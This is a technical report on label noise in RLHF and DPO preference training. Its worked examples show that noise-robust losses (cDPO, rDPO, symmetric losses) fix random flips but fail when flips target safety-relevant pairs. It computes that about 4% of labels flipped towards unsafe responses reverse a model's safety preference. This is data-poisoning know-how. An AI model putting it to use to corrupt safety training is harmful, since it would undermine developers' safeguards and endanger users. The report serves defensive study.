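# Directional and random corruption of preference labels in RLHF: why noise-robust losses fail when errors favour unsafe responses

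## Preference labels, reward models and the ways a label can be wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training language models on comparisons. An annotator (a person or another model) reads a prompt with two responses and labels the preferred one. The prompt, responses and label form a *preference pair*. Training then makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. Developers use preference pairs both to make models more helpful and to stop them from giving dangerous answers. Some labels are wrong, and the damage depends on how many are wrong and which pairs they belong to. The best-known remedies assume that errors are equally likely on every pair.

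### From a label to a training signal

A label is a single choice between two texts, and training needs a number to push on. The usual bridge is a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance of winning depend on the gap between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

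Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 3 points higher wins about 95%.

In the older form of RLHF, developers first fit a separate network, the reward model, to a dataset of such comparisons. Writing $y_w$ for the response that the label names as the winner and $y_l$ for the loser, they minimise the logistic loss

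$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The loss is close to zero when the reward model scores the labelled winner far above the loser, and it grows steadily as the winner's score falls further below the loser's. A second stage then trains the language model, called the *policy*, to produce high-reward responses. A penalty with weight $\beta$ keeps the policy from drifting too far from the *reference policy*, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training.

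Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the two stages collapse into one. For any given reward, the policy that best trades reward against the penalty is the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which is very expensive to estimate. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels as soon as one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference. What remains is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs with no separate reward model. It has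 the same form as the reward-model loss, but the score of a response now comes from the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$:

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the *margin* $m$, the model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the rejected one. The scores are rewards in a reward model and scaled log-ratios against the reference policy in DPO. In both cases the loss on one pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$, so the analysis of wrong labels mostly concerns $m$.

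A DPO update raises the probability of the labelled winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight proportional to $\sigma(-m)$. Suppose the model already ranks a pair correctly by 3. A correct label on that pair has margin 3 and weight 0.05, so it hardly moves anything. A reversed label has margin $-3$ and weight 0.95, and pulls about twenty times as hard. The same arithmetic fixes where training settles. If a share $q$ of the labels on a set of comparable pairs favours the better response, the two pulls balance when the model scores the better response ahead by

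$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

This is positive when $q$ is above one half and negative when it is below. A model trained to the minimum of this loss predicts the majority label for pairs it cannot tell apart, even when that label is wrong.

### Flips, disagreement and ties

A *flip* is a label that marks the wrong response of a pair as preferred. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, write it as a swap in which the row $(x, y_w, y_l)$ becomes $(x, y_l, y_w)$. The wording of the prompt and both responses doesn't change, so a reader who inspects the texts for signs of tampering will find none.

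A label can go against the majority without being a flip. For example, if a user writes that their dog has died, one response might offer a few warm sentences and another might explain how to arrange a cremation. Two careful annotators may choose differently, and both labels would accurately record their preferences. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for this disagreement. If one response scores 1 higher than the other, about 27% of honest comparisons will still favour the lower-scoring one.

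Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, keep the two things apart by splitting annotation into stages. Annotators first label according to what they actually prefer, and some outside factor, such as distraction or malicious editing, then reverses part of the result. Let $p$ be the *clean rate*, the share of comparable pairs whose label favours the better response before any corruption, and $q$ the *observed rate*, the same share afterwards. If each label flips with probability $\varepsilon$,

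$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the observed rate is 0.74. Honest annotators who split 74 to 26, with no flips, would produce the same rate. The dataset holds only the result of the second stage, so we cannot tell the two cases apart from this rate.

When two responses are equally good, neither label is wrong, but the annotation form usually requires one and the Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for "no preference". Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, note that developers commonly discard such pairs, as Meta did with similar responses when it trained Llama 3. If annotators would split evenly on a pair, the ideal margin is zero, and DPO should leave the relative odds of the two responses as they were in the reference policy. When Chen and colleagues kept near-ties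 in the data with a forced winner, ordinary DPO performed worse on translation and summarisation and stayed closer to the reference policy. A forced label on a tie therefore weakens the training signal but doesn't reverse it as a flipped label does.

Distinguishing flips from ties matters for repair, because a flipped label should be reversed and a tie should be ignored. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) gives each training pair separate weights for being clean, flipped or tied, based on its current margin. On a dataset with several human judgements per pair, the average tie weight was 0.081 where annotators agreed unanimously, 0.090 where they diverged and 0.100 where most called a tie. The order is right, but the gaps are small, and a margin near zero is poor evidence of its cause.

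### What a flip can depend on

The simplest assumption is that every pair has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of carrying a reversed label, whatever it contains. Such errors are called *random flips*, or symmetric noise. For example, an annotator asked to choose between "Canberra" and "Sydney" as the capital of Australia knows the answer but clicks "Sydney" by mistake, and would have been just as likely to misclick on any other pair. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) call symmetric noise the standard noise model in *Provably Robust DPO* and assume $\varepsilon$ is below one half. Two modified versions of the DPO loss, cDPO and rDPO, are based on this noise model.

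Flips can also depend on *position*, meaning which response the annotator saw first. A tired annotator choosing between two summaries of a news article might find the first tolerable and pick it without reading the second, which is better. The error rate then depends on whether the better response came first or second. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this case reduces to random flips. Swapping the two responses reverses both the label and the sign of the score difference, so the loss stays the same. Randomly shuffling the order within each pair therefore doesn't change the loss, and after shuffling a single error rate applies, which is the average of the two rates weighted by how common each kind of pair is. In the paper's example, the first response is better in 80% of pairs, and annotators never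 err on those but err half the time on the rest, so the equivalent random rate is 10%. *ROPO* (2024) makes the same point in a sentence to justify studying only random flips.

The reduction holds only if the order in which responses are listed is independent of their properties. Nishimori and colleagues motivate their work with an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's output to GPT-3.5's regardless of quality. This example breaks the condition because which model wrote a response is a property of the response, not of its position on the screen. Shuffling the order leaves the errors on exactly those pairs in which GPT-3.5 did better. The paper acknowledges as a limitation that its analysis assumes noise independent of content.

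Flips that depend on content are called *structured flips* here, though the technical literature mostly uses "instance-dependent noise". For example, an annotator who rewards length compares two answers to "How many legs does a spider have?" and prefers a well-written paragraph that concludes "six" to the correct answer, "Eight". An analysis of structured flips should consider both which pairs are mislabelled and which responses the errors favour. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on which pairs are mislabelled, noting that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more inconsistent labels. Xu and colleagues let the flip probability vary with length, among other features, but they use the average length of the two responses and the absolute gap between them, neither of which changes if the responses are swapped. Their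 model can therefore represent unreliable labels on pairs with a large length gap, but not a bias towards the longer response.

*Directional corruption* is the structured case in which the errors favour unsafe responses. The prompt is "Can I mix bleach and ammonia to clean the bath?" One response warns that the mixture gives off toxic gas; the other is "Yes, the two together clean better." The label names the second. What separates this from the Canberra misclick is the rest of the dataset, where other safety warnings lose in the same way while labels on capitals and spiders stay correct. An attacker can produce the pattern on purpose, though it does not take an attacker. (Usage varies: Cho and colleagues use "directional" for any pair whose label points clearly one way, so that a misclick on Canberra would count.)

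### The overall rate and the rate that matters

Published noise figures are nearly always a single percentage for a whole dataset, so even an accurate figure leaves out how the errors are spread. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags suspicious labels, over five public collections. It flagged 1.44% of the samples in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58% in HelpSteer, 6.09% in UltraFeedback, 38.97% in HH-RLHF and 47.77% in the Stanford Human Preferences data. The flagged samples are not confirmed errors, because a tool of this kind can't reliably distinguish a flipped label from a tie or an honest minority view. It would be surprising if nearly half the labels in a usable dataset were mistakes.

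In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 pairs, 800 are *safety-relevant*, meaning that one response is safer than the other. Honest labels would always favour the safer response, but 500 labels in the dataset are flipped, an overall rate of 5%. If the flips are random, about 40 of them are in safety-relevant pairs, and 95% of the labels in that group are still right. The balance formula then puts the safer response ahead by $\log(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$. If all 500 flips are in safety-relevant pairs, the error rate in that group is 62.5% and the balance point is $\log(0.375/0.625) \approx -0.5$, so the model learns to prefer the unsafe response even though 95% of the dataset's labels are correct.

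In general, when all flips fall inside one group, the flip rate within that group is the overall rate divided by the group's share of the data. Most of the group's labels are therefore wrong once the overall rate exceeds half that share, which is 4% for the 800 pairs above. A guarantee based on the total number of flips in the dataset, such as the upper limit that Yang and colleagues give their defender, can therefore allow a much higher flip rate within a small group.

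Some direct evidence suggests that the same error rate can do different amounts of harm, but it comes from ordinary text classification. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports that, with 20% of labels wrong, a classifier lost 3.4 points of accuracy when the errors were scattered over all topics and 7.4 points when each topic's errors all went to the topic it most resembled, based on one training run per setting. For reward models, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that scores on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test, stayed between 0.74 and 0.90 in every noise condition except fully random labels, and suggests that safety preferences carry a clearer signal. This is reassuring about random errors but not about directional ones, which remove that signal.

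### Where a label came from

*Provenance* is information about which annotator gave a label, or when and from which source it entered the dataset. The bleach label looks more suspicious if the same account produced 400 others like it in a single afternoon. The DPO loss doesn't use this information, since it takes only a prompt, a winner and a loser. *Trusted labels*, a small set that someone has checked and knows to be right, are a second kind of outside information.

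*Provenance-free correction* repairs the data or the training using only the prompts, the responses, the labels and the model being trained. The name is descriptive rather than an established term, but the setting is fairly common. PLC-DPO works this way, using the policy's own margin as evidence. The defender that Yang and colleagues describe is in a similar position. It has the possibly corrupted dataset and knows a limit on the number of flipped labels, but has no clean labels or clean validation data.

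In the invented dataset above, such a method would be given 300 labels for the safer response and 500 for the riskier one. Annotators who honestly preferred the riskier answers could have produced the same 800 labels. The question is whether a loss or repair method can correct the errors without information about their direction.

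## Why noise-robust losses work when flips are random

A loss can correct for random flips without knowing which labels are wrong, because such flips change every preference by the same rule. Collecting the terms in $p$ turns the earlier formula for the observed rate into

$$q = (1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

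Random flips multiply the better response's lead over an even split, $p - \tfrac12$, by $1-2\varepsilon$. This multiplier is positive when $\varepsilon$ is below one half, so $q$ stays on the same side of one half as $p$. For example, if honest annotators favour the better response 90% of the time and 7% of labels then flip, the lead falls from 0.4 to 0.344 and the observed rate $q$ is 0.844. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the lead is zero for any $p$, and above 0.5 the majority reverses.

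Random flips also preserve the order between groups of pairs. If annotators are surer about arithmetic than about poetry, the corrupted labels still favour the better response more often on arithmetic. However, the flips weaken the preference that DPO learns. With unlimited data, the margin in the example converges to $\log(0.844/0.156) \approx 1.69$, instead of the $\log 9 \approx 2.20$ that clean labels would give. The margin shrinks most for near-unanimous judgements. If every honest annotator agrees, the margin grows without bound under clean labels, but 7% random flips limit it to about 2.59.

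### What random flips cost ordinary DPO

A smaller lead is harder to detect in a finite dataset. In a sample of $n$ comparable pairs, the share of labels favouring the better response differs from $q$ by up to about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ through chance alone. If flips multiply the lead by $1-2\varepsilon$, detecting it equally reliably takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs. That is 1.35 times as many at 7% flips, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%.

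Early measurements fit this picture. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained T5-Large (770 million parameters) to summarise Reddit posts and hold helpful conversations. A larger model (11 billion parameters) judged which response was truly better, so the researchers knew every correct label and could flip exactly as many as they chose. They then ran ordinary DPO and counted how often the same judge preferred the trained model's output to the pre-DPO model's.

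Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The multiplier probably explains the steeper drop, since going from no flips to 10% removes a fifth of the lead, while going from 40% to 45% removes half of what remains. Training still helped at 45% noise, with a win rate above one half, but did harm at 50%, where the labels held no information.

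Gao and colleagues also tried standard remedies for overfitting. A stronger penalty for moving away from the reference policy did not help and sometimes hurt, and a higher dropout rate (dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training) clearly hurt. Discarding pairs whose responses the judge rated as similar improved results when the errors fell mainly on close calls, even though the best setting removed more than half the data. It did not help against random flips, because clear pairs were flipped as often as close ones. They conclude that the rate of noise matters more than its type, but none of the three types they tested favours one kind of response over another.

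Later theory made the dependence on data more precise. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study ordinary DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which replace the logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss. They represent each prompt as a point on a high-dimensional sphere. The points form two clusters, and the correct preference in one cluster is the opposite of that in the other. After a limited number of training steps on $N$ pairs, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly stays close to zero, provided the clusters are far enough apart and

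$$\varepsilon \le \tfrac{1}{2} - \mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ measures how tightly packed the clusters are. With enough data and tight clusters, the tolerated rate comes close to one half. Loose clusters are expensive, because the required $N$ grows at least as fast as $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2\big)$, up to logarithmic factors. The dependence on $\varepsilon$ is the same as in the counting argument above.

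Im and Li tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with two sets of questions from Anthropic, one about willingness to make acausal trades and one about a desire to remove safety precautions. They raised the flip rate from 0 to 50% in steps of five points and averaged ten runs per setting. In the model's internal representation, the two sides of the acausal-trade questions were 18.3 units apart, and those of the safety questions only 5.1. Accuracy began its steady decline at a lower flip rate on the safety questions than on the acausal-trade questions. On the safety questions, flips did less harm to an instruction-tuned version of the model, which separated the two sides by 7.2 units, and more harm to a smaller model, which separated them by 3.3. These results count somewhat against the suggestion in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that safety preferences carry an especially clear signal, although two sets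 of questions are too few to refute it. For poorly separated data, Im and Li recommend switching to a noise-aware loss such as Dr. DPO, which reweights pairs.

### Smoothing the labels with cDPO

Conservative DPO, or cDPO, treats each label as wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. Write $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$ for the ordinary DPO loss at margin $z$. The cDPO loss mixes in a little of the loss for the opposite label:

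$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}}(z) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z).$$

To find where training settles, take a group of comparable pairs and let $m$ be the model's score for the better response minus its score for the worse one. A share $q$ of the labels gives margin $m$ and the rest give $-m$, so the average loss is $a\,\ell(m) + (1-a)\,\ell(-m)$ with $a = (1-\varepsilon)q + \varepsilon(1-q)$. Its derivative in $m$ is $\sigma(m) - a$, and the minimum lies at

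$$\sigma(m) = (1-\varepsilon)\,q + \varepsilon\,(1-q).$$

This is the flip formula with $q$ in place of $p$. The labels have already gone through one round of flips, and cDPO adds a second round inside the loss, so the lead is now $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times its clean size. In the running example, cDPO fits 0.796, which is further from the true 0.9 than the 0.844 that plain DPO would fit.

The benefit of cDPO is that it limits how confidently the model can memorise a wrong label, though the model still learns it. A large language model can often tell its training pairs apart, and most pairs appear with only one label, so the observed rate for such a pair is effectively 0 or 1. Plain DPO then pushes the margin towards infinity in the direction of the label, while cDPO stops it at $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 2.59 for $\varepsilon = 0.07$. The fitted value is above one half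 exactly when $q$ is, so smoothing never changes which response wins.

Chowdhury and colleagues derive cDPO from the probability of the observed label, $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(z) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-z)$. The negative logarithm of this probability is a natural loss for noisy labels, and cDPO is an upper bound on it. They object that both losses are biased, because averaging either one over noisy labels does not give the DPO loss on clean labels. This objection is weaker for the likelihood loss, because its average is smallest when $(1-2\varepsilon)\sigma(m) + \varepsilon = q$, which gives $\sigma(m) = p$. The extra shrinkage in cDPO comes from replacing the likelihood loss with its upper bound.

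Developers also smooth labels when they train separate reward models. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, each with the examples in a different order, and looked for pairs whose label contradicted the models' average score. About a quarter of the pairs did. In one of their most successful recipes, they smoothed only those labels. They say that smoothing and flipping labels both help "provided that you can accurately identify noisy preference data". cDPO, by contrast, applies the same $\varepsilon$ to every pair without trying to identify the noisy ones.

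### Cancelling the flips with rDPO

Robust DPO, or rDPO, subtracts the loss for the opposite label where cDPO adds it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}(z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Natarajan and colleagues proposed this kind of correction for ordinary classification in 2013. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) describes the corrected loss as having the same average on noisy data as the original loss has on clean data. To check this for one pair, suppose the correct label gives margin $z$. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the label is kept and the loss is the expression above. With probability $\varepsilon$ it flips, which swaps $z$ and $-z$ in that expression. In the numerator of the average, the coefficients of $\ell(-z)$ are $-\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ and $+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, which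 cancel. The coefficients of $\ell(z)$ add up to $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2 = 1-2\varepsilon$, and dividing by the denominator removes this factor, leaving the clean loss $\ell(z)$.

Over a group of comparable pairs, the same steps as for cDPO put the minimum at

$$\sigma(m) = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

This is the flip formula solved for $p$. In the example it gives $(0.844 - 0.07)/0.86 = 0.9$, the clean rate.

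The three losses are closer relatives than their formulas suggest. As Chowdhury and colleagues show, the weight with which a label pulls on the model differs between them only by a constant:

| Loss | Weight of a label with margin $m$ | Weight at $m = 3$ | Weight at $m = -3$ | Fitted rate when $p = 0.9$ | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\sigma(-m)$ | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.844 | 1.69 |
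| cDPO | $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$ | −0.02 | 0.88 | 0.796 | 1.36 |
| rDPO | $\sigma(-m) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$ | 0.13 | 1.03 | 0.900 | 2.20 |

All the numbers are for $\varepsilon = 0.07$. The negative entry means that cDPO lowers a margin of 3, which is above the cap of 2.59. rDPO gives every label the same extra weight, including the wrong ones. A flipped label therefore does more damage under rDPO than under plain DPO, but the method still works because correct labels outnumber flipped ones.

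The constant creates two practical difficulties. First, the weight under rDPO never falls to zero, so on a pair that the model can memorise, the margin grows forever and the loss drops without limit. *Provably Robust DPO* rules this out by assuming bounded scores, but someone training a large network has to stop early or limit the scores some other way. Second, $\varepsilon$ has to be right. If the true rate is 7% and the developer enters 3%, rDPO fits 0.866. If the developer enters 15%, it fits 0.991, and from about 16% upwards the formula gives a probability above 1, which no finite margin can produce. A wrong setting below one half distorts the strength of a preference but cannot reverse it, because the fitted value stays on the same side of one half as $q$.

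Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is known, and in practice they tune it by cross-validation. When flips are random, a validation set with flipped labels can still be used to compare models. A model that ranks a share $a$ of clean pairs correctly agrees with a share $(1-2\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon$ of the noisy labels, so on average the better model also scores higher on the noisy set.

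Correcting the bias does not restore the information lost to the flips. For simple policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of features, Chowdhury and colleagues bound the shortfall in reward by a quantity proportional to $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. Matching the guarantee for clean data therefore takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs, the same factor as in the counting argument. Gao and colleagues cite estimates that 19 to 37% of crowd workers' preference labels are noisy. If all of those were random flips, matching the clean guarantee would take about 2.6 to 15 times as many pairs.

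In their main experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the first 20 tokens of film reviews and used a sentiment classifier's score for positive tone as the true reward. They kept only pairs whose rewards clearly differed, took 10,000 of them for training and flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps, DPO trained on clean labels had a mean reward of 0.99. On the noisy labels, plain DPO reached 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and rDPO 0.99. This ranking of the methods matches the fitted rates in the table.

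When they trained separate reward models and then optimised the policy with reinforcement learning, however, smoothing scored 0.87, compared with 0.78 for the plain loss and 0.94 for the rDPO correction. The caps that smoothing imposes may matter more in that pipeline, though the experiment doesn't isolate the reason. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with Llama-2-7B and $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1, DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 45.8%, cDPO by 39.2% and rDPO by 51.2%. The sentiment task comes close to ideal conditions for rDPO, because the researchers introduced the flips themselves, exactly as randomly as the loss assumes.

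### Losses that don't need the flip rate

A different choice of loss makes the correction unnecessary. A loss is *symmetric* if its values for a label and for the opposite label always add up to the same constant:

$$\ell(z) + \ell(-z) = K.$$

The logistic loss of DPO fails this test, because the sum grows as the margin moves away from zero in either direction. The sigmoid loss, $\ell(z) = \sigma(-z)$, passes with $K = 1$. Under random flips the expected loss on a pair becomes

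$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\big(K - \ell(z)\big) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon K.$$

The flips multiply the clean loss by a positive number and add a constant. Neither changes which model has the lowest loss, and the training procedure does not use $\varepsilon$. Nishimori and colleagues prove the corresponding result for reward models, that a model with a lower symmetric loss than another on the noisy labels also has a lower loss on the clean ones.

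Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, found that 0-1 loss, which counts errors, tolerates label noise well. Squared error tolerates only uniform noise, and the other losses they examined, including the logistic loss, don't tolerate even that. Plain DPO can still keep the right order under random flips because the logistic loss preserves that order when the model can give each kind of pair its own margin. Counterexamples can arise only when pairs share parameters and the model has to trade accuracy on some against accuracy on others. Real networks are somewhere between these cases.

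Training a model to minimise its error count directly is impractical, because a small change in the model usually leaves the count unchanged and gives no direction for improvement. The sigmoid loss is a smooth version of the count. The size of its gradient with respect to the margin $m$ is $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.25 at zero and falls to 0.045 at both 3 and −3. Once the model ranks a pair correctly by 3, a flipped label has about one-twentieth of the effect it has in DPO. However, the loss also does equally little to correct a pair that the model ranks wrongly by 3, even when the label is right.

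A model trained with a symmetric loss also learns less about the strength of a preference. For a group of comparable pairs, the average loss is $(2q-1)\,\ell(m)$ plus a constant. If the model can set $m$ freely, an infinite $m$ minimises the sigmoid loss whether annotators favour the better response 55% or 95% of the time. Nishimori and colleagues argue that the order of the responses is enough. They prove that any reward that ranks all responses correctly yields a policy with a higher true reward than the reference policy, provided that the responses are not all equally good and the reference policy gives each some probability. But beating the reference policy is a fairly low bar, and a developer who must weigh a slight gain in style against a serious error would also want to know how strong each preference is.

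SymPO, a method from Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, puts the DPO margin into a symmetric loss. In the journal version of *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2026), they describe its results at high noise as "competitive or higher" compared with existing robust methods, a more modest claim than the theory might suggest.

### Flip rates that vary from pair to pair

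So far every pair has had the same flip rate. Ghosh and colleagues ask what happens to a symmetric loss when each example $x$ has its own rate $\eta(x)$. They work with ordinary two-class labels, but the argument applies to preference pairs if $x$ stands for the prompt with its two responses. The average loss of a model $f$ on the noisy data is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-2\eta(x))\,\ell_f(x)\big] + K\,\mathbb{E}[\eta(x)],$$

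where $\ell_f(x)$ is the loss of $f$ on the correct label of $x$. The last term doesn't depend on the model. The flips have turned the clean loss into a weighted average in which noisier examples count for less.

Reweighting is harmless if every flip rate is below one half, which keeps all the weights positive, and some model achieves a clean loss of exactly zero. Such a model has zero loss on every example, so it remains the best under any positive weights. If no model achieves zero clean loss, every model has errors on some examples, and the weights can change which examples the trained model gets wrong. The damage is limited if the best clean loss is small. When it equals $r$ and the highest flip rate is $\eta_{\max}$, the model trained on noisy labels has a clean loss of at most $r/(1-2\eta_{\max})$. At a highest flip rate of 40%, this bound is five times the best possible loss, and it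 becomes useless as the rate approaches one half.

The sigmoid loss is always above zero, so it cannot meet the second condition exactly. Ghosh and colleagues prove that it is enough for some model to classify every clean example correctly, provided the sigmoid is steep enough around zero. These results apply to the average loss over unlimited data, and Ghosh and colleagues say that formally extending them to finite samples needs more work.

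Honest annotators disagree about preferences, so requiring perfect accuracy seems unrealistic. To handle this disagreement, Ghosh and colleagues suggest defining the clean label as the one the majority would give, and counting each honest minority label as a flip whose probability depends on the example. Applied to preference pairs, the theorem then requires a model that can rank every pair as the honest majority does. It also requires that honest dissent and real flips together make up less than half the labels on each pair. Errors may still cluster, for instance on long or confusing responses, as long as the majority label is right on those pairs too.

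In a remark rather than a theorem, Im and Li say they expect their guarantee to hold under varying rates too, with the average rate in place of $\varepsilon$, because their proof limits the total number of flipped labels. This is plausible if the error-prone pairs are scattered evenly over both clusters, but the average rate can be the same whether or not they are. The condition in Ghosh and colleagues' theorem applies to the worst-affected pairs. If the flips in the earlier invented dataset all fall on safety-relevant pairs, most labels in that group are wrong, so the theorem offers no protection.

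## Why the same losses fail when flips favour unsafe responses

The lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that training goes wrong. A worked example on a small dataset shows what each loss learns when the flips fall on safety-relevant pairs and all favour the riskier response. The example and its arithmetic are original to this report.

### The same 700 flips, scattered and aimed

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 preference pairs, of which 9,000 contain responses that differ only in helpfulness and 1,000 contain responses that differ only in safety. Honest annotators favour the better response 90% of the time in both groups, so the safety group starts with 900 labels for the safer response and 100 for the riskier one. The model can distinguish the two groups and fits a separate margin to each.

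Now suppose someone flips 700 of the 900 labels that favour the safer response, or 7% of all labels. The safety group then has 200 labels for the safer response and 800 for the riskier one, so its observed rate $q$ is 0.2, while the helpfulness group stays at 0.9. If the 700 flips were random instead, about 630 would fall on helpfulness pairs and 70 on safety pairs, and $q$ would be 0.844 in both groups.

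Suppose the developer knows the overall flip rate exactly and sets $\varepsilon = 0.07$ in both cases. The minimiser formulas of the previous section then give these fitted margins for the better response over the worse one:

| Labels | Loss | Helpfulness margin | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | DPO | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 700 random flips | DPO | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 700 random flips | cDPO | 1.36 | 1.36 |
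| 700 random flips | rDPO | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 700 flips towards the riskier response | DPO | 2.20 | −1.39 |
| 700 flips towards the riskier response | cDPO | 1.69 | −1.14 |
| 700 flips towards the riskier response | rDPO | 3.32 | −1.73 |

rDPO repairs the random flips completely. Under the directional ones all three losses rank the riskier response first, and rDPO has the worst safety margin of the three even though the developer entered the correct overall rate. Its correction enlarges every observed lead, because random flips would have shrunk it. In the safety group the riskier response holds the lead, so the correction enlarges the error.

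rDPO also overstates helpfulness. It corrects for flips that never happened in that group and fits a win rate of 96.5%, although honest annotators agreed only 90% of the time. cDPO makes the safety error somewhat smaller, but only because it shrinks every margin, including the helpfulness margins that needed no change.

The two distortions add up when helpfulness and safety favour different responses. If one response is more helpful, the other is safer, and the scores for the two qualities add, a model trained on the clean labels would score the responses equally. With directional flips, the helpful but risky response leads by 3.58 under DPO, 2.83 under cDPO and 5.05 under rDPO, where its predicted win rate is above 99%.

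A developer who suspects more noise might raise $\varepsilon$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises that values between 0.05 and 0.2 cover most real annotation noise. Within that range, raising $\varepsilon$ worsens rDPO's safety error. The safety margin is −1.61 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and −2.56 at 0.15, and at 0.2 it falls without limit. The helpfulness margin already grows without limit from $\varepsilon = 0.1$. A setting well above one half would rank the safer response higher, but it would also reverse the preferences in the 9,000 helpfulness pairs, since the same $\varepsilon$ applies to every pair.

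### How many flips reverse a preference

If a share $\rho$ of the labels that favour the safer response turns, the observed rate falls from $p$ to $p(1-\rho)$. The fitted preference reverses when this drops below one half:

$$p\,(1-\rho) < \tfrac12, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \rho > 1 - \frac{1}{2p}.$$

With $p = 0.9$, the critical share is four ninths. Flipping 400 of the 900 labels that favour the safer response splits the safety group 500 to 500, and one more flip gives the riskier response a majority. Those 401 flips are about 4% of the dataset.

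For a group that makes up a share $s$ of the data, the preference reverses once flips exceed a share $s\,(p - \tfrac12)$ of the whole dataset. The earlier rule, that the overall flip rate must exceed half the group's share, is the special case where annotators are unanimous. When annotators honestly disagree, fewer flips are needed. If they had favoured the safer response only 70% of the time, 200 flips would have produced a tie.

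Scattering 700 flips at random lowers the fitted preference in each group by only 0.056, while 700 directional flips lower the safety group's by 0.7, or 12.5 times as much. A factor of 10 arises because the directional flips all fall in a tenth of the data. The remaining factor of 1.25 arises because some random flips change a label from the riskier response to the safer one, which partly cancels the damage.

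Four percent is small compared with the noise in real preference data, which work cited by Im and Li puts above 25% in datasets such as HH-RLHF. That estimate doesn't measure which responses the errors favour, and most errors may favour neither safe nor unsafe responses, but it could easily include 4% that favour unsafe ones.

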